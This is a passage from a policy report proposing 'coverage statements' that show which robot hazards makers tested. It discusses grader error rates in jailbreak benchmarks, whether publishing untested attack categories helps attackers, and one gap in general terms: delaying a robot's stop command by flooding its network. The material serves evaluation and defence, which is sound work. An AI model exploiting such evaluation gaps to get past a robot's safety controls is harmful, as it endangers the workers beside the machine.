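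| Hitting someone with the arm | Tested, 50 | Tested, 50 | Not tested | No suitable dummy |
| Trapping someone against a shelf | Tested, 50 | Tested, 50 | Not tested | Trials planned for next year |
| Driving into someone | Tested, 50 | Tested, 50 | Not tested | Maker relies on the laser scanner |
| Pulling a shelf over | Tested, 50 | Not tested | Not tested | Simulator has no loaded shelves |
| Handing someone an open blade | Tested, 50 | Not tested | Not tested | Maker expects no blades in stock |
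| Leaving goods against a heater | Tested, 50 | Not tested | Not tested | Simulator cannot represent heat |
| Putting incompatible chemicals together | Tested, 50 | Not tested | Not tested | Grader cannot tell what is in a bottle |

The maker tested 13 of the 24 cells, or 54 per cent. It tested all 8 cells in the text layer, which covers what the model says, but only 4 of 8 in the action layer and 1 of 8 in the physical layer. The total gives a written refusal the same weight as 60 trials with a real arm, so a buyer who saw only the 54 per cent would miss this imbalance and might think that the maker had done about half the work.

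The form should therefore give a fraction for each layer and no total. Ando would similarly report a robot's readiness for deployment as a set of scores rather than an average. A robot that fell short on something critical, such as safety or security, could not make up for it by being good at its job.

Fractions by layer can still mislead if the maker chooses which hazards to list. If this maker deleted the four hazards it tested only in text, its total would rise from 54 to 75 per cent, and its physical coverage from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4, without another trial being run.

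A buyer would learn more from some of the reasons than from the fractions. A buyer whose warehouse stocks box cutters would know that the maker's assumption about blades was wrong for that site, and one who stores bleach would know to keep it away from the robot. In both cases the buyer knows something about the site that the maker doesn't, and the form lets the buyer compare it with the maker's reasons.

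### How much can 60 trials show?

The one physical cell looks reassuring. Suppose the robot handed over 60 boxes and dropped none. If its true drop rate is *p*, the chance of 60 clean handovers in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. By convention, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time. That rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

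For 60 trials, the upper limit is 3/60, or 5 per cent. At that rate, a warehouse robot making 200 handovers a day would drop ten boxes a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 60 trials without a drop are too few to distinguish a robot that never drops a box from one that drops several a day.

The number of trials is useful even if a coverage statement omits the results, because it limits what any result could show. A buyer who reads "60 trials" knows that the maker cannot have demonstrated a failure rate much below 5 per cent, even if no trial failed. With one dropped box, the limit would be about 8 per cent.

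Sixty is a respectable number for this field. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that practical constraints often limit evaluations of robot arms to between 10 and 60 trials. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent. F1-STD-001 requires at least 20 scenarios for each kind of attack, but even if a system passed all 20, the attack could still succeed 14 per cent of the time.

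Testing for rarer failures takes far more trials. To show that the robot drops less than one box a month, or one in 6,000 handovers, the maker would need 18,000 handovers without a drop, which is 90 days of work at the warehouse's normal pace. Few makers will do that before every sale. They could run most of the trials in simulation, but then the buyer needs to know how closely drops in the simulator match drops in an aisle.

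The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and robot trials often aren't. Another survey, also called *Physical AI*, points out that shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous running can make results more alike. If the 60 handovers were ten near-identical repeats of each of six set-ups, they might provide little more evidence than six trials. Six trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 39 per cent. The form could include the number of different set-ups as well as the number of trials.

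Some trials should not count. The robot test in *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* had 200 scenarios, and in five of them the software recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. A robot that did nothing would have scored 2.5 per cent, so the researchers excluded those five and reported results for the other 195. Safety trials have a similar problem, because a robot that never picks up the box cannot drop it. If the robot never picked up the box in 20 of the 60 trials, only 40 tested the hazard, and the upper limit rises from 5 to 7.5 per cent, or 15 boxes a day. The same correction would have removed most of Llama 4 Maverick's apparent safety in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

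A maker can learn more from each trial by measuring the result instead of marking it pass or fail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a comparison of robot controllers that needed 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 when the testers scored how far each robot got. That saving was for task performance, but a similar one seems plausible for safety if testers recorded the force of each contact or how close the arm came to a person, because pass-or-fail results don't distinguish a near miss from a safe trial.

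### Lines for middleware and updates

The grid doesn't cover the software that carries messages between the robot's parts, or changes the manufacturer makes after testing. Either can make a safe robot dangerous without changing how the model judges hazards.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose a benchmark for this side of a robot. Among other things, it would test whether a robot keeps to its limits when a sensor degrades or messages slow down, how long a person takes to gain control, whether tasks still work after a software upgrade, and whether the logs show who authorised an action. These questions apply to the machine as a whole and not to one hazard, so they need separate lines. The invented maker's entries might be:

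| Line | Status | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command arrives in time | Partly tested | 30 stops in normal network traffic, none in heavy traffic |
| Degraded camera or position signal | Not tested | Maker has no way to create the fault safely |
| Person takes control | Tested | 40 attempts across all declared conditions |
| Software updates since the tests | Not tested | Robots now run VLA 4.2; all tests used 4.1 |
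| Instructions in other languages | Not applicable | The robot takes orders only from the warehouse's own software |

The update line affects every other entry. The maker tested version 4.1, but the warehouse robot is running 4.2, so strictly speaking its physical coverage is 0 in 8 rather than 1 in 8. That may be too harsh if the update only fixed a typing error on a screen, but it is fair if the maker retrained the VLA, because retraining can change any movement the arm makes.

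Failure-First's *Embodied AI Governance Proposal* would require re-evaluation whenever the model is updated, the place of use changes or someone discovers a new kind of attack. It does not specify how large an update must be to count, so a maker that updates its model weekly would apparently have to repeat the evaluation every week. A more practical rule might let the maker repeat a fixed sample of tests after each update and mark the other cells with the version it last tested. Readers could then see that a result was, for example, three versions old and decide whether that mattered.

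### Why the grader needs a field

Every "tested" in the grid depends on a grader's verdicts, and graders make mistakes in both directions.

Failure-First's own grader wrongly flagged 12 of 39 harmless outputs, or 31 per cent. With so few outputs, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 46 per cent, and it applies only to that one model. Such a grader adds about 30 percentage points to the attack success rate only when real successes are rare, because only harmless outputs can produce false alarms. Failure-First concludes that it adds that much to any attack success rate. A grader that caught every real success would report 38 per cent if 10 per cent of attacks really succeeded, and 79 per cent if 70 per cent did.

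*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whether users can trick chatbots into unsafe answers, gives its graders' error rates. The graders judged 16.4 per cent of hazardous answers to be safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones. The designers accepted the false alarms to miss fewer hazards. If a chatbot gave unsafe answers 5 per cent of the time, these graders would flag about 40 per cent of its answers, and a reader who did not know the error rates would think it eight times worse than it is. According to the paper, the errors may vary between kinds of attack, so a reader cannot simply subtract them.

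For a maker's safety claims, missed hazards are the more serious error, and they raise the upper limit that the rule of three gives for the failure rate. The invented maker's grader caught 42 of 50 dangerous outputs, or 84 per cent. Fifty clean text trials therefore count as only about 42, and the limit rises from 6 to about 7 per cent. If the grader caught only half of dangerous outputs, the limit would be 12 per cent.

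Changing the grader can change the result even when the model's answers stay the same. Erez, Hofman and colleagues showed this in *When Scanners Lie* (March 2026) using Garak, a widely used program that attacks language models and reports how often the attacks succeed. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and graded the answers twice, once with Garak's usual graders, most of which look for set words or patterns, and once with a language model. The two sets of grades differed on more than 5 per cent of answers in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. The choice of grader could move a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. The study tested text models rather than robots, but a maker filling in the text column would use the same kinds of grader.

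Two graders can also report the same total but give different verdicts on most outputs. In Failure-First, two small models graded the same 58 outputs, and each produced an attack success rate of 72.4 per cent, but their verdicts matched on only 32 per cent of the outputs. If the maker used those verdicts to decide which failures to fix, the decision would depend largely on which grader it chose.

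Serious problems can occur even at the physical layer, even though a program can measure where everything ended up there. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) found one in VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard that penalises robot models for unsafe events such as knocking an object over. The leaderboard's older grading program compared an object's position with the wrong starting point. For one group of objects, that point was about 7 centimetres too high, so they seemed to have fallen before the robot moved. When Jiang ran the program on a robot that stood still throughout, the program recorded objects in this group as fallen in all 1,950 trials.

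The program penalised a fall only when the robot completed its task, so better robots received larger penalties. Jiang scored the same recorded runs with the old program and its replacement. The penalty for π0 dropped from 6.4 to 1.1, while the penalty for SmolVLA, a weaker model, rose from 3.9 to 15.3, so a buyer comparing penalties would have picked a different robot. VLA-Arena's developers had described the revision as a bug fix that broke nothing, and 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries are consistent with the old program. Jiang does not consider the new scores a sound measure of safety either, because the new program penalises robots heavily for failing.

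Jiang recommends that leaderboards publish a version card listing the exact release of the grading program, the simulator version, the starting positions and the random seeds. A coverage statement would need to list the grader's version alongside the robot's.

When testers can't read a trial's outcome from a simulator, they increasingly show a video of the trial to a vision-language model. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) showed 13 such models 2,197 recorded attempts and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The best model got about one in four wrong, after adjusting for the mix of successes and failures. The models did well when they could see which object had moved, but little better than guessing when the answer depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success. Most of the models trained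 specifically for this task did worse than general-purpose ones.

The best model in that study, Gemini 3 Flash, is now old, and current models may do better. The study also covered success rather than harm. But contact matters in several rows of the grid, and a grader that cannot tell whether a gripper touched a peg might not recognize whether it touched a hand.

To address this, F1-STD-001 requires two graders. This would reveal disagreement, but it may not improve accuracy much. When Navasardyan and colleagues combined their three best models by majority vote, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.78, at about three times the cost. In Erez and colleagues' study, a vote among three language models was slightly less accurate than the best model alone.

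Checking the grader against people seems a better use of the effort. Failure-First recommends comparing the grader's verdicts with human ones on at least 50 cases before relying on it. Fifty cases are enough to catch a bad grader, but too few to measure a good one's error rate precisely, because five errors in 50 would be compatible with a true rate from 4 to 21 per cent. Jiang's other test takes even less effort. The maker runs the grader on a robot that does nothing, so any accident the grader reports is an error.

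## Who should file it, and who should see it?

No single firm could complete a coverage statement honestly, so each firm in the supply chain should fill in the part it knows about. The statement should accompany the robot to its workplace. The regulator and the buyer need to see nearly all of it, while the public needs to see less. The people who work beside the robot need a separate page written for them.

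### What each firm can know

Four firms stand behind the warehouse robot, and each can test things that the others can't.

| Firm | What it can know and test | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, its refusals, its behaviour on a few robots | The customer's robot, tools and workplace |
| Robot maker | Motor force, stopping distance, maximum load | What a model will tell the arm to do |
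| Integrator | The assembled robot, with its gripper, scanner and software | How the developer trained the model |
| Deployer | The stock, the floor, the shifts, the habits of the staff | The inside of the model |

A developer that sells access to its model over the internet knows least about the workplace. Google DeepMind supplies ER 2 this way and requires no particular hardware, so it may never learn what kind of machine a customer connects. On its older safety page, Google DeepMind tells customers they are responsible for using the models and any equipment "safely and appropriately". But the integrator only sends pictures and receives answers, and cannot inspect the model.

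Robot safety standards already divide responsibility by what each firm can foresee. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the ISO 10218 standard, covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and Part 2 covers misuse that the integrator could. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the US version adds a third part for the firm that uses the robot. It also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because the robot is only one component of its interaction with people. What a robot arm is holding also affects safety, so a claim that the arm is safe around people means little without that detail.

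### One robot arm in two workplaces

Failure-First divides the work between an evaluator and the deployer. Before the robot goes into use, an evaluator with no commercial ties to the developer or the deployer tests it against known kinds of attack and reports what the tests left out. The deployer, with the evaluator's support, then compares the results with its own workplace.

Failure-First gives the example of a robot arm that is vulnerable to dangerous instructions when it handles sharp objects. From the same test results, someone running a kitchen full of knives would rate the arm as high risk, and someone running a foam-packaging plant would rate it as low risk.

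The example is hypothetical, and it works only because the evaluator tested sharp objects. If the evaluator had tested only blunt ones, the kitchen might have received a clean report, and its manager would have needed the entry "sharp objects: not tested" to know that the report did not apply to the kitchen. Deployers can also underestimate the risk. A foam-packaging plant may well have box cutters on the benches, which a manager thinking only about the foam would overlook.

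### Three ways to divide the filing

Suppose one developer supplies 20 integrators, and each installs robots at ten sites. If only the developer files, one document covers all 200 workplaces. This takes little effort, and buyers can easily compare developers, but the document describes only the conditions in the developer's own laboratory.

If the deployers file instead, they produce 200 documents, each from a firm that knows its own stock and floor. But every deployer needs information about the model, so the developer may receive 200 requests for mostly the same facts. A small warehouse with no engineers might copy the sales brochure into the form.

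Under the third arrangement, the developer and the robot maker each write their part once, the 20 integrators add theirs, and the 200 deployers each add a page about their site. That makes 222 contributions, but most are short, and the developer deals only with its 20 customers.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, recommends a similar chain for the information that suppliers owe to makers of high-risk systems under the AI Act. Schnurr thinks the alternative, a direct agreement between the final maker and every supplier, is often impractical because the final maker may not know who all the suppliers are, and a supplier may not know where its product ends up.

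Parts of this arrangement already exist. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that a firm that becomes a model's legal provider by modifying it documents only its changes, as an addition to the original developer's file. For robots, Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* cites a section of ISO 10218 listing everything an integrator should give the user, including a manual on the whole installation, its intended use and its limits. A coverage statement could be a chapter of that manual.

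Disclosure fails if one firm in the supply chain stays silent. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but Schnurr notes that it does little to specify what those suppliers can demand from their own. He would also let a supplier avoid the duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, unless its marketing or other conduct showed that it had accepted them. This exemption would suit large suppliers, and the research programme behind his paper received support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others, though Schnurr states that the views are his own. If the integrator had to enter "developer did not disclose" in the relevant cells of a coverage statement, a buyer comparing two robots could see which developer had answered.

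The firms might also each test their own part but not the combination. The developer could try the VLA on a different arm while the robot maker tried the robot's actual arm with conventional software, and together they could fill most of the grid. Each entry should therefore name the firm and the machine it used, and only trials on the assembled robot, which the integrator is best placed to run, should count towards its physical column.

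A household has no deployer to write the final page. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* asks who would be liable if a home robot injured someone, and the possibilities it lists include an owner who gave a vague command. But a family is unlikely to assess how a robot could crush someone in its living room, so the seller would have to write that page too and state whether it had tested the robot around stairs, pets and toddlers.

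### When to file again

Failure-First's proposal leaves open how large a change must be before a robot needs a new evaluation. EU product law offers a possible threshold. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives it as a rule of thumb: a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so requires new protective measures. The maker must then reassess the product, but need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

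A coverage statement could use a lower threshold, because amending a form costs far less than a new conformity assessment. These four events should each trigger an amendment:

| Event | Example at the warehouse | Who amends | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | The developer retrains the VLA | Developer and integrator | Old results keep their version number; the integrator repeats a sample of tests |
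| New task | The robot starts handing out tools | Integrator | New rows for the tools' hazards |
| New site | The company opens a warehouse with sloping floors | Deployer | A new site page |
| New kind of hazard | The warehouse begins to stock bleach | Whoever learns of it first | A new row, marked "not tested" until someone tests it |

Skipping the unaffected tests saves work only when engineers can tell what a change affects. They know a new battery will not alter whether the model recognises a bottle of bleach, but they cannot tell what retraining has altered, so the integrator then has to rerun a sample of the tests. Ando treats a move to a new site and a model update as separate phases of testing, since a robot that copes with one may not cope with the other.

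An update can also harm a part of the system that nobody changed. In a hypothetical case from Schnurr, a hospital uses one program to score patients' surgical risk and another to sound an alarm if they deteriorate on the ward. The scoring program's vendor retrains it on newer patients, and its scores become more accurate. The alarm may then get worse, because its vendor had calibrated it to the old scores. Yet neither program may have changed enough to need a new assessment. The same could happen to a robot if Google DeepMind improved a reasoning model that gave instructions to another firm's VLA. The integrator should therefore amend the statement when any component changes, so suppliers must tell it about their updates.

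Schnurr also observes that a maker can choose how broadly to define its first assessment, which affects how many later changes count as foreseen. A coverage statement would discourage the maker from defining it too broadly. If the maker declared that its robot could work on slopes, on wet floors and in crowds, it would have to test all three or list them as untested. A narrower declaration would make the form look more complete, but the maker would have to amend the declaration each time a customer wanted to use the robot in other conditions.

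### Which version each reader gets

Readers of a coverage statement have different decisions to make, and they could receive different versions.

| Reader | Decision | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to inspect or object | Everything, including the test procedures |
| Buyer | Whether to buy, and what safeguards to add | Every cell, with trial numbers and reasons, partly in confidence |
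| Co-workers | Where to stand, and when to stop the robot | One page on hazards and safeguards |
| Public | Whether to accept the robot in a shop or street | Hazards, layers, status and software version |

Schnurr proposes similar tiers of disclosure for AI suppliers, who would publish general information, share performance figures and test procedures with customers under confidentiality agreements, and give the most sensitive material to a regulator or trusted third party. For higher-risk robots, Failure-First proposes publishing the kinds of attack tested and the coverage statement but withholding operational details. The two proposals are compatible if the public learns what the maker tested and the buyer also learns how the tests were done.

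The public version matters most to people who have no contract with these firms, such as pedestrians who share the pavement with delivery robots. They cannot ask the makers for a confidential briefing.

But publishing the technical form would probably not inform co-workers. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide to company reporting, rates how useful each kind of report is to different readers. It lists regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers among the main readers of model cards, but not labour groups. The ratings are the organisation's general judgement, not survey results, but few warehouse workers are likely to read model cards.

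### Trade secrets

A maker could object that the form would expose its business, and some entries might. "Trials planned for next year" hints at a product schedule, and a deployer's page could show what the deployer stores and where. Ando warns that records from robots in use may contain customers' processes, maps of their buildings and commercially sensitive details of failures. Schnurr says suppliers may regard performance figures as sensitive because disclosure could affect competition.

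But a coverage statement can omit code, model weights, training data and even pass rates. If it shows that a maker has never tested its arm with a person under the shelf, a rival could use that fact in an advertisement but could not copy anything from it. The maker's embarrassment is a weak reason for secrecy, since the buyer needs the same fact to keep people safe.

The harder cases involve technical detail, such as a failure that reveals how the control software works. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online text of the law, requires some developers to disclose known failure modes while protecting trade secrets. It doesn't specify what to do when a failure mode is a trade secret, but it allows the Commission's AI Office to publish model contract terms for suppliers, which could settle which details they must hand over.

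Giving the secret only to the regulator only partly solves the problem. Schnurr points out that Article 25 provides no separate legal basis for this, because the supplier owes the information to the firm building the high-risk system. An integrator also cannot design a safeguard against a hazard that only the regulator knows about. A maker should therefore be able to withhold the details of a test from the buyer, but never whether it ran the test. The cell could read "tested, details filed with the regulator".

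### Would a list of gaps help attackers?

Publishing some entries could help an attacker. On its form, the invented maker disclosed that it had tested the stop command in normal network traffic but never in heavy traffic. Someone who wanted to hurt a worker might flood the network first. But the maker also disclosed that nobody had tested whether the robot would leave goods against a heater. A careless instruction is enough to cause that hazard, and keeping it secret would make an accident more likely.

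Failure-First is mainly concerned with weaknesses that have no fix. In software security, a researcher usually tells the company about a flaw, the company fixes it, and the researcher then publishes the details, often after 90 days. Failure-First argues that this process breaks down when a robot's surroundings make an ordinary instruction dangerous, because the developer has no fix to offer. It calls the result the "disclosure paradox", in which warnings help people least with the weaknesses they most need to know about, while giving attackers tested examples.

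The paradox overstates how helpless the defenders are. In the *HazardArena* experiments, examples of refusal nearly eliminated hazardous completions on a real arm, so developers can reduce at least some of these weaknesses. The paradox is much weaker if "defenders" also includes deployers, the people who run the workplace, because they don't need a software repair. They can lock away the knives, put a barrier around the arm or lower its speed. Failure-First recommends barriers and speed limits in its own governance proposal.

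Its evidence is also thin. Failure-First applies the paradox to attacks that graders classify as harmless more than 40 per cent of the time. In the group it considers most dangerous, graders classified nine of 20 outputs (45 per cent) as harmless, so one different verdict would have brought the group down to the threshold. Failure-First acknowledges that the true rate could be from 26 to 66 per cent.

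Failure-First suggests three ways to publish such findings. A researcher could describe the general pattern without worked examples, as Failure-First does now, publish the examples with a way to detect them, or hold the examples back for 12 to 24 months. Failure-First recommends the second option. Its proposed detection method is to give the grader a description of the surroundings, but it had recorded that experiment as "not attempted".

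A coverage statement only needs to give the general pattern, because it lists categories rather than worked examples. An attacker would learn little from "Not tested against ordinary instructions in dangerous surroundings" that researchers haven't already published. For the stop command, the public version could read "partly tested", while the regulator and the deployer would also be told about the heavy network traffic. The deployer could then give the robot its own network. With 200 deployers, some of these details would probably leak, so withholding them from the public version would reduce the risk to the public but not remove it.

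Delay is less suitable for a coverage statement. A robot may work beside people throughout a 12-month embargo, so its deployer needs to know about any gap in its evaluation from the first day. At most, a regulator could delay the public version of a specific entry while the deployer added a safeguard. Failure-First would set a fixed end to any embargo, however the vendor responded, because vendors have an incentive not to disclose weaknesses in their products.

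### What to tell the people beside the robot

Failure-First argues that workers have a right to know whether anyone has tested the robot against attacks, that the tests have blind spots, and that some risk remains. It also proposes telling them that their main protection comes from barriers, speed limits and emergency stops, not from the model's safety training. A notice like this gives attackers very little useful information. Employers would share it through safety committees and short briefings, because workers will not read technical reports.

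The notice could still mislead workers if it only listed the safeguards. The warehouse robot's laser scanner, for example, does not protect anyone from a falling box. The notice should list each hazard with the safeguard against it, or state that there is none. One entry might read: "The scanner does not protect you from a dropped load. Never kneel under a raised box." To write this, the deployer has to check each hazard, and may find some that it had wrongly assumed the scanner covered.

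Workers may also want to check what their employer tells them. New South Wales passed a law in February 2026 that lets union officials with safety permits who suspect a breach require an employer to help them inspect a "digital work system". SafeWork NSW's *Digital Work Systems Guidelines* says the term covers algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms, which seems to include a robot's control software. According to OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*, officials must give 48 hours' notice, and they can use this power only once the regulator's guidelines are in place. An official who inspected the warehouse robot under this law might see its software and settings, but would learn little about which hazards its maker had tested unless the employer also had a coverage statement.

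## What happened when other industries had to disclose their testing?

Most disclosures came late or not at all. Fewer than half of the self-driving companies in the United States published a safety self-assessment, and researchers sponsored by companies, universities and government reported about 41 per cent of clinical trials on time. A search of 391 employers found 18 bias audits under a New York City law on hiring algorithms.

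The clinical-trial rule has the best record, mainly because a public register shows which results are missing. In New York, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that discloses nothing is breaking the law or has nothing to disclose.

| | Self-driving vehicles | Clinical trials | Hiring algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2017 | Law of 2007, clear rules since 2017 | Since July 2023 |
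| Compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What firms disclose | Their approach to 12 areas of safety | The results of each trial | A yearly bias audit and a notice to applicants |
| Disclosures found | 27 of 59 companies, by October 2024 | 1,722 of 4,209 trials on time, by September 2019 | 18 audits at 391 employers, in late 2023 |
| Can outsiders tell who should have disclosed? | Roughly | Yes, with few exceptions | No |
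| Maximum penalty | None | Over $10,000 a day per trial | $1,500 a day per violation |

### Self-driving vehicles

NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator, published voluntary guidance on self-driving vehicles in September 2017. It encouraged companies testing or deploying these vehicles to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment, a document explaining how they dealt with twelve areas of safety. The self-assessment is the closest precedent for a coverage statement, because a self-driving car is embodied AI and the document is supposed to cover how the company tests it.

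NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about renewing the scheme, lists the twelve areas and estimates how long a company would need to write about each. The right-hand column below gives the closest matching part of a coverage statement, where there is one.

| Area of safety | Hours | Nearest part of a coverage statement |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | 30 | Hazard classes |
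| Where and when the vehicle may drive itself | 25 | Operating conditions |
| Detecting and responding to objects and events | 45 | Hazard classes |
| What the vehicle does when something fails | 90 | Lines on faults and human control |
| Validation methods | 90 | Layers, trials, simulated or real |
| Communication with people | 25 | Line on human control |
| Cybersecurity | 25 | Kinds of attack |
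| Protection in a crash | 25 | None |
| Behaviour after a crash | 25 | None |
| Data recording | 90 | None |
| Consumer education and training | 45 | Notice to co-workers |
| Federal, state and local laws | 85 | None |

The total is 600 hours, which NHTSA values at about $70,600 per company. Operating conditions and validation methods, the two areas closest to a coverage statement, account for 115 of those hours, or about $13,500. This is a rough estimate of the cost of writing a coverage statement, excluding the cost of running the tests.

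None of the twelve headings covers what the company left untested. A company could describe its test track in detail and never mention that it hadn't driven there in snow. It could also choose its own layout and wording. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* gives an example, on crash protection, of the kind of summary a company "may want to provide".

To count the companies that might file, NHTSA combined its own index of self-assessments with California's list of permit holders and the companies that had reported incidents, then removed those no longer operating in the United States. That left 59 companies, of which 27 had published a self-assessment in seven years. NHTSA had previously estimated the paperwork at 12,000 hours a year, which implies 20 filings a year at 600 hours each. The actual average over the latest three years was four.

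NHTSA's own dates suggest that some of the 27 companies had updated their full documents, though the agency was not aware of any that had. A June 2019 presentation hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, lists 16 published self-assessments, and ten of those entries are still in the index. Yet NHTSA's notice dates only two of the 27 documents to 2018 or 2019 and gives no date for another six. At least two of the ten must therefore have later dates, so either those companies replaced their documents or NHTSA recorded the wrong dates, and nobody could use such records to follow changes in a company's testing.

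Some filings have also disappeared from the index. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page now has 26 entries and names nine others that NHTSA removed for broken links, including Uber's and Lyft's. BMW is on neither list, although it once had a self-assessment on the site. Because NHTSA links to company websites and keeps no copies on the page, a self-assessment can disappear when a company closes or redesigns its site. A robot may outlast its maker, so a regulator would need to store coverage statements itself.

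Tesla is on neither list. NVIDIA is on the current one, although its model card for the humanoid robot model GR00T N1.7 reports no safety tests. NHTSA's request may have led NVIDIA to disclose more about cars than it volunteers about robots, but a filing could still contain very little about tests.

Early reviewers thought the documents contained very little. When three companies had filed and 55 had permits to test self-driving cars in California, John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained that there were no real standards for the contents and that the filings were "much more like slick marketing brochures" than evidence of tests passed. The group's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* had already used the lack of filings to argue against voluntary standards, when only Waymo had published an assessment.

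A later, more favorable review, the Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*, found that the documents had generally become more informative over time and rated BMW's among the most thorough. Both assessments may be right, since companies could write whatever they liked and we would expect their documents to differ.

In its comments on the renewal, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, criticized NHTSA for not asking companies how they would share data that could "validate or contradict safety claims". The institute wanted companies to explain where they would publish crash data and exposure data, such as miles driven. Readers need both to calculate a crash rate.

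The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them continually. It had first recommended both in 2019, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. NHTSA replied in 2025 that it was only renewing its permission to collect the documents and that changing the guidance was a separate matter. The self-assessments remain voluntary, and the permission to collect them runs until April 2028. Companies must separately report certain crashes.

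### Clinical trials

If researchers publish only their successful trials, a treatment looks better than it is. In 2007, Congress passed a law that requires the sponsors of certain trials (the companies, universities or agencies responsible for them) to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. Sponsors must post them within one year after the last participant is measured for the trial's main outcome.

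For almost a decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled the question with criteria tied to specific entries in the register. It also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day a trial was overdue.

This let outsiders measure compliance by computer. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the register in September 2019, when it contained 316,342 trials. Their software removed trials that the law did not cover, trials that were not yet due and 666 with official permission to delay reporting. It then checked whether each of the remaining 4,209 had results, and when the sponsor had submitted them.

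Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9 per cent) and late for another 964. They had reported no results for the remaining 1,523. The median delay was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows, and the proportion reported on time had not improved since July 2018. US government trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4 per cent.

Large and commercial sponsors were more likely to report on time. After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for non-commercial sponsors outside the federal government, and about 12 times as high for the most experienced quarter of sponsors as for the least experienced. The gap may reflect staff and routine more than willingness, since a large company can employ people to submit results, while a small hospital may not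 know the rule exists. For the same reason, small integrators would probably have the worst record of filing coverage statements.

The FDA did not fine anyone in the period studied. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion in fines by September 2019. The fine was then $12,103 a day, adjusted for inflation, so a sponsor whose trial was a year overdue could have owed about $4.4 million. The FDA told the researchers in 2018 that it aimed for voluntary compliance and would concentrate on riskier trials and repeat offenders. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than three years after the first results were due under the new rule. The 40.9 per cent figure predates that notice, so it does not show how sponsors have behaved since.

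The European Union had a similar rule, with similar compliance. According to an earlier study by the same group, sponsors there had reported results for 49.5 per cent of the trials that were due.

The clinical trial rule requires results, which a coverage statement could omit. It also applies to individual studies rather than to everything a maker should have tested. Its most useful feature for robots is that sponsors must register a trial before it has results, which makes a missing result visible. If robot makers had to register their planned safety tests, a maker could not run eight and disclose only the four whose results it liked. Makers could still try out tests privately and register the ones they expected to pass. They could hide this more easily than trial sponsors could, because clinical trials involve hospitals and patients, while a maker can test a robot on a dummy in its own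 laboratory.

The law also makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their register entries, so DeVito and colleagues treat a sponsor as in breach even if its trial appears overdue only because it entered the wrong date. The register withholds some details about unapproved products as commercially confidential. This leaves a small gap, because the researchers had to exclude trials where those details determined whether the law applied. Robot disclosure would have a similar gap if makers could keep secret the facts that determine whether they have to file.

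### Hiring algorithms in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

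An auditor compares how often the tool favours each group. For example, if it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio can still comply.

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for these disclosures as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything they had missed. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

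Wright and colleagues stress that 18 out of 391, or about 5 per cent, is not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 were using a tool that the law covers. The law applies only if software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city defines this as the employer relying solely on the tool's output, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions.

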